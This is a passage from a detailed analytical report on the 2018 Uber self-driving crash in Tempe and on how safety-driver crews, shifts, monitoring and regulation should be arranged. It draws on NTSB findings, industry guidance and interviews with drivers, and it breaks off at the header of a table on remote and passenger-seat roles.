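Rafaela Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, when new staff still learned both jobs, and began working alone on 25 October. By the following March, she had supervised cars in automated mode for 152 hours and completed one 11.2-mile route through Tempe 73 times.

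### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Vasquez was on her second circuit of that route in a modified Volvo XC90. The automated system had been driving without a break for 19 minutes. At 9:58 pm, the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, walked across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. There was no pedestrian crossing at that point. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

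NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data and from a camera that faced the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
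| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown"; expects her to stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
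| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes about 65 metres at that speed, so the car had plenty of time to stop. The car failed to slow down because the software could not predict her path.

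The software predicted an object's path partly from its classification. It predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It also used the object's past positions, but it discarded them every time the classification changed. Because Herzberg's classification kept changing, the software kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber trained the drivers to watch for them.

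The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the system to delay its response for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the driver took over, but it gave the driver no alert. Some press accounts, including IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, reported that the alert sounded when the delay began, but according to the final report, it sounded only when the delay ended. If a collision was by then unavoidable, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

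Removing the much-discussed one-second delay would probably not have saved Herzberg by itself. Uber also limited the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³, so the system would have needed more than a second to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². On a rough calculation, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

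An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would not have been enough either. The Californian test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert, which would have left Vasquez less than 0.4 seconds. A driver could have prevented this collision only by noticing Herzberg before the system recognised the danger.

### The time an attentive driver had

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. In about the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. On the first circuit, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres.

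The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The 4-second figure applies if the driver saw her when the radar detected her. But the car was then coming to the end of a bend, where drivers don't usually look outside their own lane. The 2-second figure applies if the driver noticed her only once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just entered the next lane.

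The estimate seems cautious. NTSB apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time before impact. But a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. Under maximum braking, this car would have stopped in about 21 metres, which it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. By the formula used for the delivery van, an attentive driver therefore had nearly a second longer to start braking than NTSB allowed, if the brakes took hold at once.

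A driver who trusted the car to respond would have had less time. If the car normally braked at 3 m/s², it should have started braking about 3.3 seconds before impact, and a driver who waited for that would have had 2.2 seconds left. That is more than in the van example and should be enough for someone with a foot already over the brake.

It is unclear how long Uber wanted its drivers to wait before intervening. According to NTSB's final report, Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the system had misclassified something. But according to NTSB's factual report, drivers were to be ready to take over "for any reason", including an unsafe manoeuvre. If drivers followed the instruction described in the final report, they would have spent some of the 2 to 4 seconds making sure a collision was imminent.

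The darkness made less difference than many people first thought. In the video from the car, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and Vasquez told police that she "came out of nowhere", according to KTNV, a television station. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car at 5 mph towards a colleague who stood in the road in similar clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres). This test exaggerates how far away a driver would notice her, because the officer was driving slowly and knew where to look. But the NTSB's investigators also visited the road at night and found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough and that nothing would have blocked the view of her.

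Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. It also argues that NTSB described this drop in performance and then contradicted its own analysis by listing the driver's failure first among the causes. The objection weakens the estimate of 2 to 4 seconds, which comes from sight lines and braking tests, not from trials with people supervising an automated car. Some attentive supervisors would have braked too late, as more than a quarter of Volvo's participants did with their obstacle. But NTSB claimed only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and that still seems right.

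### Did logging cause the crash?

The evidence does not support Vasquez's statement to investigators that she was using the tablet just before the crash. If it did, this would be a clear case of another duty leading to a death. The tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes and had displayed nothing that required any. She also said that her personal phone was in her bag, but the camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console, where she later kept looking. According to the provider's records, her account streamed a television show without interruption from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm.

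No single piece of this evidence is conclusive. The tablet did not record whether anyone was reading it, and the phone was out of the camera's view once it was in the console. But the direction of her gaze, the position of the phone and the streaming records together make a strong case, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Logging therefore did not directly cause this crash, and the crash does not prove that logging causes deaths. The direct cause was the driver's use of a phone, which Uber had already banned. Its policy prohibited drivers from using hand-held devices, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the rule. A rule that removed only the tablet would not have removed the phone.

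In its preliminary report of May 2018, issued before investigators had examined the driver's phone, the NTSB said that the driver was responsible for monitoring diagnostic messages on the console display and for logging events. Lina Karam, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, saw a contradiction in this. KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* quoted her as saying that Uber had disabled the emergency braking because it relied on an attentive driver, but had then given that driver data to monitor, which would "require them to be inattentive".

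Uber disputed this. A spokesperson told Phoenix New Times, in *NTSB Report Suggests Uber's Backup Driver More at Fault Than Car*, that Uber did not train drivers to look at diagnostics while the car was moving or require them to do anything with the information. The spokesperson said the driver's job was to watch the road and intervene.

The reply addresses the diagnostics but not the logging. The final report confirms that Uber's drivers had to promptly log events on the tablet while the car was moving. Karam was therefore right that the job contained conflicting duties, although the conflict did not cause this crash.

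NTSB also criticised the merger of the two jobs, concluding that removing the co-driver had increased the demands on the remaining person, who now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. NTSB based this judgement on the design of the job, and did not measure how often drivers looked at the tablet or how well they watched the road before and after the merger.

Its other criticism fits the crash better. A co-driver could have spotted Herzberg and shouted, and their presence would have reminded Vasquez of her job. She probably would not have looked down for 26.5 seconds with a colleague beside her watching the road. This is still a guess, because two colleagues can become careless together.

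The merger also made it harder for Uber to detect misconduct. Uber encouraged drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once drivers worked alone, nobody else was in the car to see violations.

### Why nothing else prevented the collision

Part of the case for giving safety drivers a single duty is that often nothing else will catch an error they miss. In Tempe, the lack of a backup was largely the result of Uber's own decisions.

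#### Cabin video

Each car had a camera pointed at the driver. Uber said that managers checked the recordings at random, but it could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through these checks that 18 drivers had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test car.

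These 18 are probably only some of the drivers who did it, since Uber mostly checked after a complaint. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

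Vasquez looked down so often that a supervisor who watched a few minutes of this drive would almost certainly have noticed. Whether she did the same on earlier drives is unknown, because the NTSB's published analysis of her gaze covers only this drive.

#### Volvo's automatic braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

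Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who responded in 0.83 seconds could have stopped the car, though Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond to a less urgent alert earlier in the drive.

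Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the crash, the car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90. The test car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

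The NTSB accepted that Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's collision-avoidance system but criticised the company for not fully replacing it. Uber's own software braked less hard than Volvo's, and only gently if a collision was already unavoidable.

Each of these decisions is defensible if the other safeguards work. A company can manage without Volvo's braking if its own software brakes well, and can suppress braking for a second if an attentive driver is ready to take over. It can put that driver in the car alone if somebody checks that she is watching. Uber had no safety manager whose job was to consider these decisions together. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for that.

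Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, argued in a statement attached to the final report that Uber had become complacent too. He thought the company removed the co-driver because the tests were going so well. Managers plausibly felt that way, but the prototypes still needed far too many interventions to justify that confidence.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed most of the decisions that had left the driver as the only safeguard.

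| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Logging | The driver | The person in the passenger seat, who also watches the road and the system |
| Checks on attention | Recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed | A camera that triggers a chime after several seconds of looking away, with a report to the supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
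| Volvo's warning and braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Suppressed for one second, and not used merely to reduce an impact | No suppression, and used to reduce an impact |

The driver's only job was now to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. Uber returned to this single duty 11 months before AVSC published its statement on "sole responsibility". It also fixed the technical problem it had cited as a reason for disabling Volvo's system, by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.

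Uber also changed the prediction software so that it remembered an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began to brake in time. Passing this simulation is only a minimum requirement, because the engineers had already studied the crash.

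These changes show that Uber, after two reviews of its own practices, no longer thought one person should do both jobs. It is unclear how much separating the jobs contributed to safety, because Uber made the other changes at about the same time and then drove slowly on a very short route. The NTSB gave guarded approval, concluding that adding a co-driver and a new camera system "begins to address" the failures of oversight.

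### Responsibility

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited as contributing causes Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent others and does not assign legal fault, so its findings do not determine who deserved punishment.

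Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. As Fortune (2018) pointed out, this removed the possibility that a civil case would set a precedent on liability for self-driving cars. In March 2019, the prosecutor for Yavapai County found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*. She handled the case because Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a conflict of interest. She did not explain her reasoning, as Gizmodo noted, but said the investigation should continue.

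In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that road safety campaigners had criticised the charge, concerned that the law was holding only the person behind the wheel to account, and not her employer or the vehicle's maker.

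The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

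Uber decided how the software would brake, whether Volvo's system would be on, how many people would sit in the car and whether anyone would watch the recordings. Vasquez, the safety driver, made none of these decisions but was the only one to face a criminal charge. Uber said its system relied on an attentive operator, which made her the safeguard for all its other decisions, although people are known to be bad at staying alert while monitoring an automated system.

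But Vasquez had more control than the people Elish mainly has in mind. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and probably at least two seconds to respond. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s online pages, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It probably isn't, but she did not need to. The article also calls the car Level 3, whereas the NTSB considered it Level 4 in intent, but a safety driver's duty is the same at either level.

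There is a good case for holding the safety driver personally responsible. She was trained and rested, and she knew the route and Uber's ban on phones. Complacency can explain why someone's eyes drift from the road after 73 uneventful circuits, and perhaps why watching a show seemed safe, but it is a much weaker excuse for having the show playing from about the start of the drive. The NTSB called her longest look away a clear example of deliberate distraction, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of complacency. Herzberg had never agreed to take part in the test, and other safety drivers might take the phone ban less seriously if nobody were held responsible for breaking it so badly.

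This case justifies blaming Vasquez but doesn't excuse Uber. Two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death if either could easily have prevented it. Vasquez could have put the phone away, and Uber could have watched a few minutes of video, which it had good reason to do after catching 18 drivers with phones. Punishing one driver also does little to change the next driver's working conditions, whereas Uber's changes in December 2018 applied to everyone who sat in its cars.

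Criminal law is poorly suited to dividing responsibility between a safety driver and the company that designed the job. Prosecutors can show what one person did on one evening much more easily than they can prove that a company's many separate decisions amounted to a crime. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no court decided how much of the responsibility for a missed intervention belongs to each.

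## Crews, shifts and monitoring: what the rule requires in practice

When Uber gave its safety drivers a single job again, it also changed its crews, shifts and monitoring. Such arrangements cost money, but they let drivers follow an instruction to do nothing except supervise. AVSC's guidance of November 2019 takes a similar approach for the whole industry. The five companies that contributed to it were Uber, Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota.

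### The second person

AVSC recommends crews of at least two for early-stage testing and wants their duties clearly divided. Neither the safety driver nor the co-driver may use a personal device while the system is driving.

AVSC takes its definition of "early-stage" from a US defence acquisition guide, where the term means demonstrating a prototype in its real operating environment. That could describe almost any test on a public road, so the recommendation applies more widely than the term suggests. But AVSC gives no mileage or error rate at which the stage ends, so a company that wants to save a salary can decide that its system is no longer early-stage.

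The most detailed account of such a crew at work is an article by Jim Park on self-driving trucks, republished by Advanced Fleet Management Consulting. At the developers Waymo and TuSimple, the driver watches the road through the windows and mirrors. A software technician in the right-hand seat watches a laptop that shows what the system has detected around the truck, and calls it out. When the technician says "left corner pocket", meaning that a vehicle is at the truck's left rear corner, the driver looks in the mirror and confirms it.

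At Waymo, either crew member can say "disengage", and the driver then takes over. At TuSimple, the technician may only make recommendations, so that it is clear who decides. TuSimple's rule suits a decision about whether to continue down a road, but Waymo's is better in an emergency, because a driver with 1.7 seconds left shouldn't use any of that time to consider a recommendation.

The technician's screen shows only what the system has detected, so the technician can't call out a pedestrian the system has missed. The crew catches that error only if the driver sees somebody the technician hasn't mentioned. The technician can help more with errors that appear on the screen before the vehicle acts on them. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg for about four seconds, and a technician might well have found that odd enough to mention.

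Drivers also need time to respond to a warning. Californian test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert. If a driver responds to a shout equally fast, a co-driver in the van example has less than 0.9 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and say so. A co-driver can therefore help with a hazard that develops slowly, such as a person walking across several lanes, but hardly at all when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

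The driver may also watch less carefully because a colleague is watching too. For example, a driver working alone might miss 10 of every 100 dangerous errors. Suppose half of the missed errors leave time for a warning, and the co-driver catches 70% of those. If the driver stays as careful as before, the pair miss 6.5 errors in 100. But if the driver relaxes and would miss 16 without help, the pair miss 10.4, slightly more than the driver missed alone.

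These figures are invented, and they overstate the pair's reliability by assuming that the two people's lapses are unrelated. Two people on the same dull motorway after lunch are likely to lose attention at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that excessive reliance on automated aids affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person won't necessarily prevent it.

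A clear division of labour reduces this problem, because a driver who knows that the co-driver is looking at a laptop has less reason to rely on them to watch the road. But a co-driver who also watches the road, as Uber's did after the crash, can catch more. On balance, it seems better to have the co-driver look up as often as the work allows and to train the driver to expect no warning.

AVSC limits talking but permits call-outs, which are about the road. Call-outs may also help to keep the crew awake. Some researchers regard conversation as a possible remedy for fatigue, and *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested this by having people in an automated car on a test track talk to a conversational software agent. Like Level 3 users, those participants didn't have to watch the road. A safety driver does, so call-outs are a safer way to stay awake than small talk.

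#### When companies drop to one person

AVSC's timing suits a co-driver who takes notes, because an immature system produces many events to log. It works less well for the co-driver's role as a second observer, because complacency is a greater danger later, when errors are rare and the company has the most reason to think it can do without a second person.

AVSC says driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures. A driver-facing camera works continuously and costs less than a second person's salary, but it can't spot a cyclist on the road. A company can reasonably go down to one person once it has automated the logging and has a monitoring system that warns the driver immediately, but not merely because the error rate has fallen. Uber had neither automated logging nor immediate warnings when it removed its co-drivers.

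### Breaks and hours

AVSC's baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated operation. Companies should adjust this for the complexity of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had since the last shift. Drivers should also feel free to take a break whenever they need one to stay focused.

There is good evidence that people get worse at watching over time, but it does not support an interval as long as two hours. In the experiments by Mackworth and by Greenlee's team, most of the decline came within the first half-hour. Studies designed to tire participants use similar periods, such as 15 minutes in *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* and seven monotonous three-minute laps in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*. Participants in these last two studies had nothing to do, so a safety driver should stay alert for longer, but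 perhaps not for two hours.

The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed usually had a break within an hour, and nearly half of the operators in the Wuhan survey were bored and tired by then. An hour between breaks therefore seems a more defensible baseline than two, and it reduces supervision time only slightly. In seven hours, a driver who takes 15 minutes off after every hour can supervise for 5.75 hours, compared with 6.25 hours if the same break comes after every two hours.

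Two qualified people can also swap seats, say every half-hour. This changes each person's task before their attention declines too far, though it isn't a rest, because the co-driver still has to concentrate. The car has to stop for each swap, and the new driver needs a moment to take in the surroundings before engaging the system.

AVSC also calls for a written policy that limits how long a person may supervise the vehicle, drive it manually and work outside it in any 24 hours. A rule that covered only supervision would let a company send out a driver who had already spent half the day repairing sensors.

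AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It refers companies instead to American limits for other transport workers:

| Work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 8 or 9 hours of flying |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours |
| Drivers carrying passengers | 10 hours of driving |
| Drivers carrying cargo | 11 hours of driving |
| Train crews | Up to 12 hours in 24 |

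These limits are a poor guide because steering keeps truck drivers occupied all day, and airline pilots usually have a colleague and plenty of time to respond in cruise. A company could let someone supervise a prototype for ten hours and still be within several of them. Uber's post-crash limit of four hours per shift is a better starting point, although no definitive research supports that figure either.

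Limits on hours also do not keep a rested driver watching the road. Rafaela Vasquez stopped watching within minutes of setting out on the night of the Tempe crash.

### Watching the driver

AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record their drivers' state. Depending on the system under test, the equipment should sound a warning if the driver seems drowsy, looks away from the road, turns their head or moves their hands too far from the wheel. If the equipment does not give immediate warnings, the company should review the recordings periodically.

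The evidence favours immediate warnings, since the longest glances away from the road disappeared in the Volvo experiment that introduced them.

Cameras that only record have been less effective. They did not keep all of Google's employees attentive in the early motorway trials, even though, according to Waymo's *Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, the employees had also had two hours' training on the system and its limitations. A recording camera did not deter Vasquez either. Drivers have little reason to worry about a recording if they believe nobody will watch it.

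Regular review needn't take long. With 20 people taking turns at the wheel each day, watching five minutes of each person's driving would take 100 minutes, a small part of a test programme's working day. Random checks are much more informative than checks that follow a complaint. If a driver uses a phone on one drive in five, a supervisor who checks ten of that driver's drives at random has an 89% chance of including at least one with phone use.

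AVSC insists that companies use mature monitoring technology and test it before using it on public roads. Otherwise the driver has to worry about an unproven monitoring system as well as an unproven vehicle. A camera that flags a mirror check as distraction will annoy the driver and may discourage mirror checks, and one that fails to detect closed eyes gives the supervisor false reassurance.

Even a good monitoring system can confirm only that a driver is awake and facing the road, so the company has to find another way to deal with excessive trust.

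### Practising failures

The best available way to prepare drivers to intervene is to let them experience failures. AVSC recommends fault-injection training before drivers go on public roads and again in refresher courses, because they rarely need their intervention skills in ordinary testing. It also recommends frequent, random tests of their responses to help them notice when their attention has wandered.

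Both truck developers described in Park's article do this on a test track. Waymo's trainers might make a car pull off to the right, for instance. Jon Rainwater, a Waymo instructor, said that taking over "when someone else is driving isn't always automatic" and that new drivers develop the instinct gradually. TuSimple said it usually took at least six months to trust a driver in the left-hand seat. These are the companies' own accounts, and they include no figures on how much the training improved anyone's performance.

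The flight simulator results give such training some indirect support, but a driver on a test track knows that something is about to go wrong. The training is probably better at teaching drivers to recognise and respond to an error than at teaching them to keep watching when nothing has happened for weeks.

AVSC rules out unannounced faults on real roads, although they would be better practice for that. It doesn't give a reason, but a good one is that testers would be deliberately endangering people who never agreed to take part. A driving simulator is an acceptable substitute for the most dangerous scenarios, although AVSC warns that it can't reproduce the feel of a real vehicle, which is often the driver's first sign that the car isn't slowing.

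### What the law requires

Companies can ignore all of this guidance without breaking a law. AVSC's practice is voluntary. It is meant to complement SAE International's guidance on testing prototypes, which is also only a recommended practice and which SAE International calls preliminary. The SAE guidance covers Level 3 prototypes, which AVSC's practice leaves out. Britain has a code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which AVSC lists among its references. BSI has also published a guide to safety operators, PAS 1884.

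| Source | Binding? | Other duties for the driver | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC, 2019 | No | Excluded while the system is driving | Recommended in early-stage testing |
| US federal guidance, 2016–2018 | No | Encourages developers to consider monitoring the driver's engagement | Describes one as usual |
| California's rules for test drivers, 2026 | Yes | No specific ban; the driver must be attentive and able to take over | Not required |
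| Chinese law, as of 2022 | Yes | Requires human supervision; some companies added other tasks | Some drivers worked alone |

In November 2019, Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, told a US Senate committee that 29 states had some kind of policy on automated vehicles and 21 had no rules on testing them (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). He pointed out that having a policy didn't mean much, since the 29 included Arizona, where a test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in 2018. The NTSB wanted states to require a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before they allowed a test, and to have experts assess it.

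California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules, set out in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the road, supervise the vehicle and be able to take over immediately. The driver must know the system's limitations and complete the company's training programme, which has to include practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

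A test driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that caused injury. They must also have no conviction in the past ten years for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The company must immediately remove any driver who no longer meets these conditions.

California regulates who may sit in the driver's seat and what that person must be able to do, but lets the company decide how to arrange the work. The requirements for test drivers do not forbid logging while the car is moving or require a co-driver, and they limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks. Companies must submit an assessment of fatigue risks for remote drivers but not for test drivers, even though the person in the car has less time to recover from a lapse.

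A reasonable argument for this approach is that a company with automatic logging and good monitoring may not need a co-driver, and that a detailed rule could soon be out of date. The DMV also now requires companies to describe their safety case, and it could question a poor arrangement then. But a requirement to be attentive is hard to enforce before a crash. The DMV can look up a traffic conviction far more easily than it can discover that a driver spends a third of the time looking down.

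#### The Pony.ai revocation

California has acted on safety drivers' driving records, which it can look up. In May 2022, the DMV revoked the permit that let Pony.ai, a developer based in California and China, test with safety drivers. While reviewing the company's renewal application, the DMV had found numerous violations on the driving records of active safety drivers, according to UPI (2022). The revocation took effect immediately. Pony.ai said the DMV had objected to three of its drivers.

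Pony.ai had 41 test vehicles and 71 safety drivers on the permit, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pony.ai Loses Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles with Driver*. It lost the permit because of about 4% of those drivers. The company could then no longer test at all, because California had suspended its permit for driverless testing the previous November after a crash in Fremont, as TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022) reported.

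When Pony.ai was criticised for failing to check its drivers' records, it replied that its cars had driven more than 6.8 million miles in automated mode without an injury, which doesn't address the complaint. A company that misses public information about its own drivers may well miss less visible problems. AVSC recommends a subscription service that reports changes to a driver's record, and California requires companies to enrol their test drivers in a similar scheme.

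A clean driving record shows that someone has mostly obeyed traffic law, but it is weak evidence of how well they will supervise a prototype after hours of watching it drive itself. The California DMV punished Pony.ai for a real failure of oversight, but there is no sign that it examined how attentive the company's drivers were. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that Pony.ai again had a permit to test with a driver by March 2025.

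### What it costs a small fleet

A hypothetical company with ten test cars illustrates the costs. It wants six hours of automated driving a day from each car. Its employees work eight-hour days, including an hour of briefings and checks, and are unavailable on 20% of working days because of leave, illness and training. Everyone earns $29 an hour, the starting rate that Waymo's contractor advertised for truck test drivers in Dallas.

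California requires a company to test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with safety drivers before it can apply to test them without safety drivers. At an average of 25 mph, that takes 2,000 hours of driving, or just under seven weeks for this fleet.

| Arrangement | Hours each person supervises per day | People on duty | People employed | Wages for 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per car, all day | 6 | 10 | 13 | $77,000 |
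| One person per car, at most four hours each | 4 | 15 | 19 | $116,000 |
| Two people per car, who swap seats | 3 | 20 | 25 | $155,000 |

A co-driver doubles the cost only when compared with having one person supervise a prototype for six hours a day. If the company already limits drivers to four hours, a second person adds just a third. Those drivers can spend part of their remaining time writing up events, practising on the track or reviewing recordings, so the company doesn't lose all of it.

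The calculation leaves out benefits, managers and the cost of the cars. An hour for preparation is also optimistic, since the truck crews in Park's article sometimes needed several. But the difference of about $77,000 between the cheapest and most expensive arrangements is small for a company that California's rules require to show it can pay $5 million in damages.

At the same rates, the difference would come to about $10.5 million over the 6.8 million miles that Pony.ai claimed. A company that tests on that scale has an incentive to remove the second person, so it should decide in advance what has to be in place before doing so.

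Pony.ai's permit listed 1.7 drivers per car, while the three arrangements in the table need 1.3, 1.9 and 2.5. The permit figure doesn't show how Pony.ai staffed its cars, because some cars may have stood idle and an engineer who never drives doesn't need to be on the permit.

### The drivers' own account

Drivers may experience these arrangements differently from how a company describes them. Chu and colleagues watched safety drivers at work, then interviewed 26 of them remotely, for about an hour each, between March and July 2022. They found participants through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, so the sample isn't representative. Two were women. Nine had left their jobs, which may have made them more willing to criticise their employers.

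Safety drivers had to do more than watch the road ahead. Cautious software often made the cars slow down or stop unexpectedly, so drivers had to watch for vehicles that might hit them from behind. Other motorists sometimes braked in front of a test car on purpose to see how it would react. Taxi drivers had bullied one participant's car at a time when the news was full of stories about automation replacing human drivers. A person coping with all this has little attention to spare for a database, even when the system makes no errors.

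Some of the danger came from co-workers' mistakes. One driver took out a car that an engineer had told him was fixed, and almost hit an obstacle. Another described an update with many strange faults that the engineers couldn't explain. The software developers didn't have to take part in road tests, and Chu and colleagues suggest that this may have made them less careful. AVSC's daily briefing on updates and known limitations addresses part of the problem, but only if the engineers know the limitations.

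Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible for offences that occurred while the system was driving. Companies might pay drivers some compensation for a penalty, but they couldn't restore the points on a licence, and a bad record could keep a driver out of other driving jobs. Two-thirds of the interviewees considered their company's way of allocating responsibility unfair. At one company, an experienced driver was held responsible for accidents caused by the novices they had trained. In California, the police can instead send the manufacturer a notice of an alleged traffic offence that occurred while the system was driving.

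Companies commonly assessed drivers on mileage and working hours as well as accidents. This undermines AVSC's advice that drivers should feel free to take breaks, since a tired driver who stops for 20 minutes loses miles. An employer who takes the advice seriously would leave mileage out of the assessment, or at least not count break time against drivers.

AVSC also wants drivers to share concerns openly, but some of the interviewees had stopped doing so. One had repeatedly reported an error at the same junction, and the car kept making it. Others kept their guesses about faults to themselves because they feared looking ignorant in front of managers or engineers. This matters particularly in two-person crews, where a driver may hesitate to contradict the engineer in the next seat about what the car is doing if the engineer has higher status.

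Many of the drivers liked the work, were proud of it, and found it satisfying when engineers fixed a problem they had reported. But they saw little future in it. Several expected to lose their jobs once the cars could drive alone, and one said that you learn nothing by staring at a car every day. Their employers have a practical reason to care, because one driver needed about a year to learn to predict his car's behaviour, and a company that can't keep its drivers longer than that will mostly have people at the wheel who are still learning.

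## Borderline roles: shuttle attendants, passenger-seat monitors and remote operators

Some people who look after automated vehicles stand among the passengers, sit in the front passenger seat or work in an office miles away, rather than sitting behind a steering wheel. Companies call them attendants, monitors or operators, but it is hard to tell from these titles whether the person could prevent a crash.

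A company should rely on a shuttle attendant, passenger-seat monitor or remote operator to correct the system's errors only if that person can see the hazard, reach controls adequate to deal with it, act in time, and give the task their full attention while the vehicle is moving. Someone who fails one of these tests may still be useful in other ways.

| Role | Sees the hazard | Has adequate controls | Can act in time | Attends to nothing else |
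|---|---|---|---|---|
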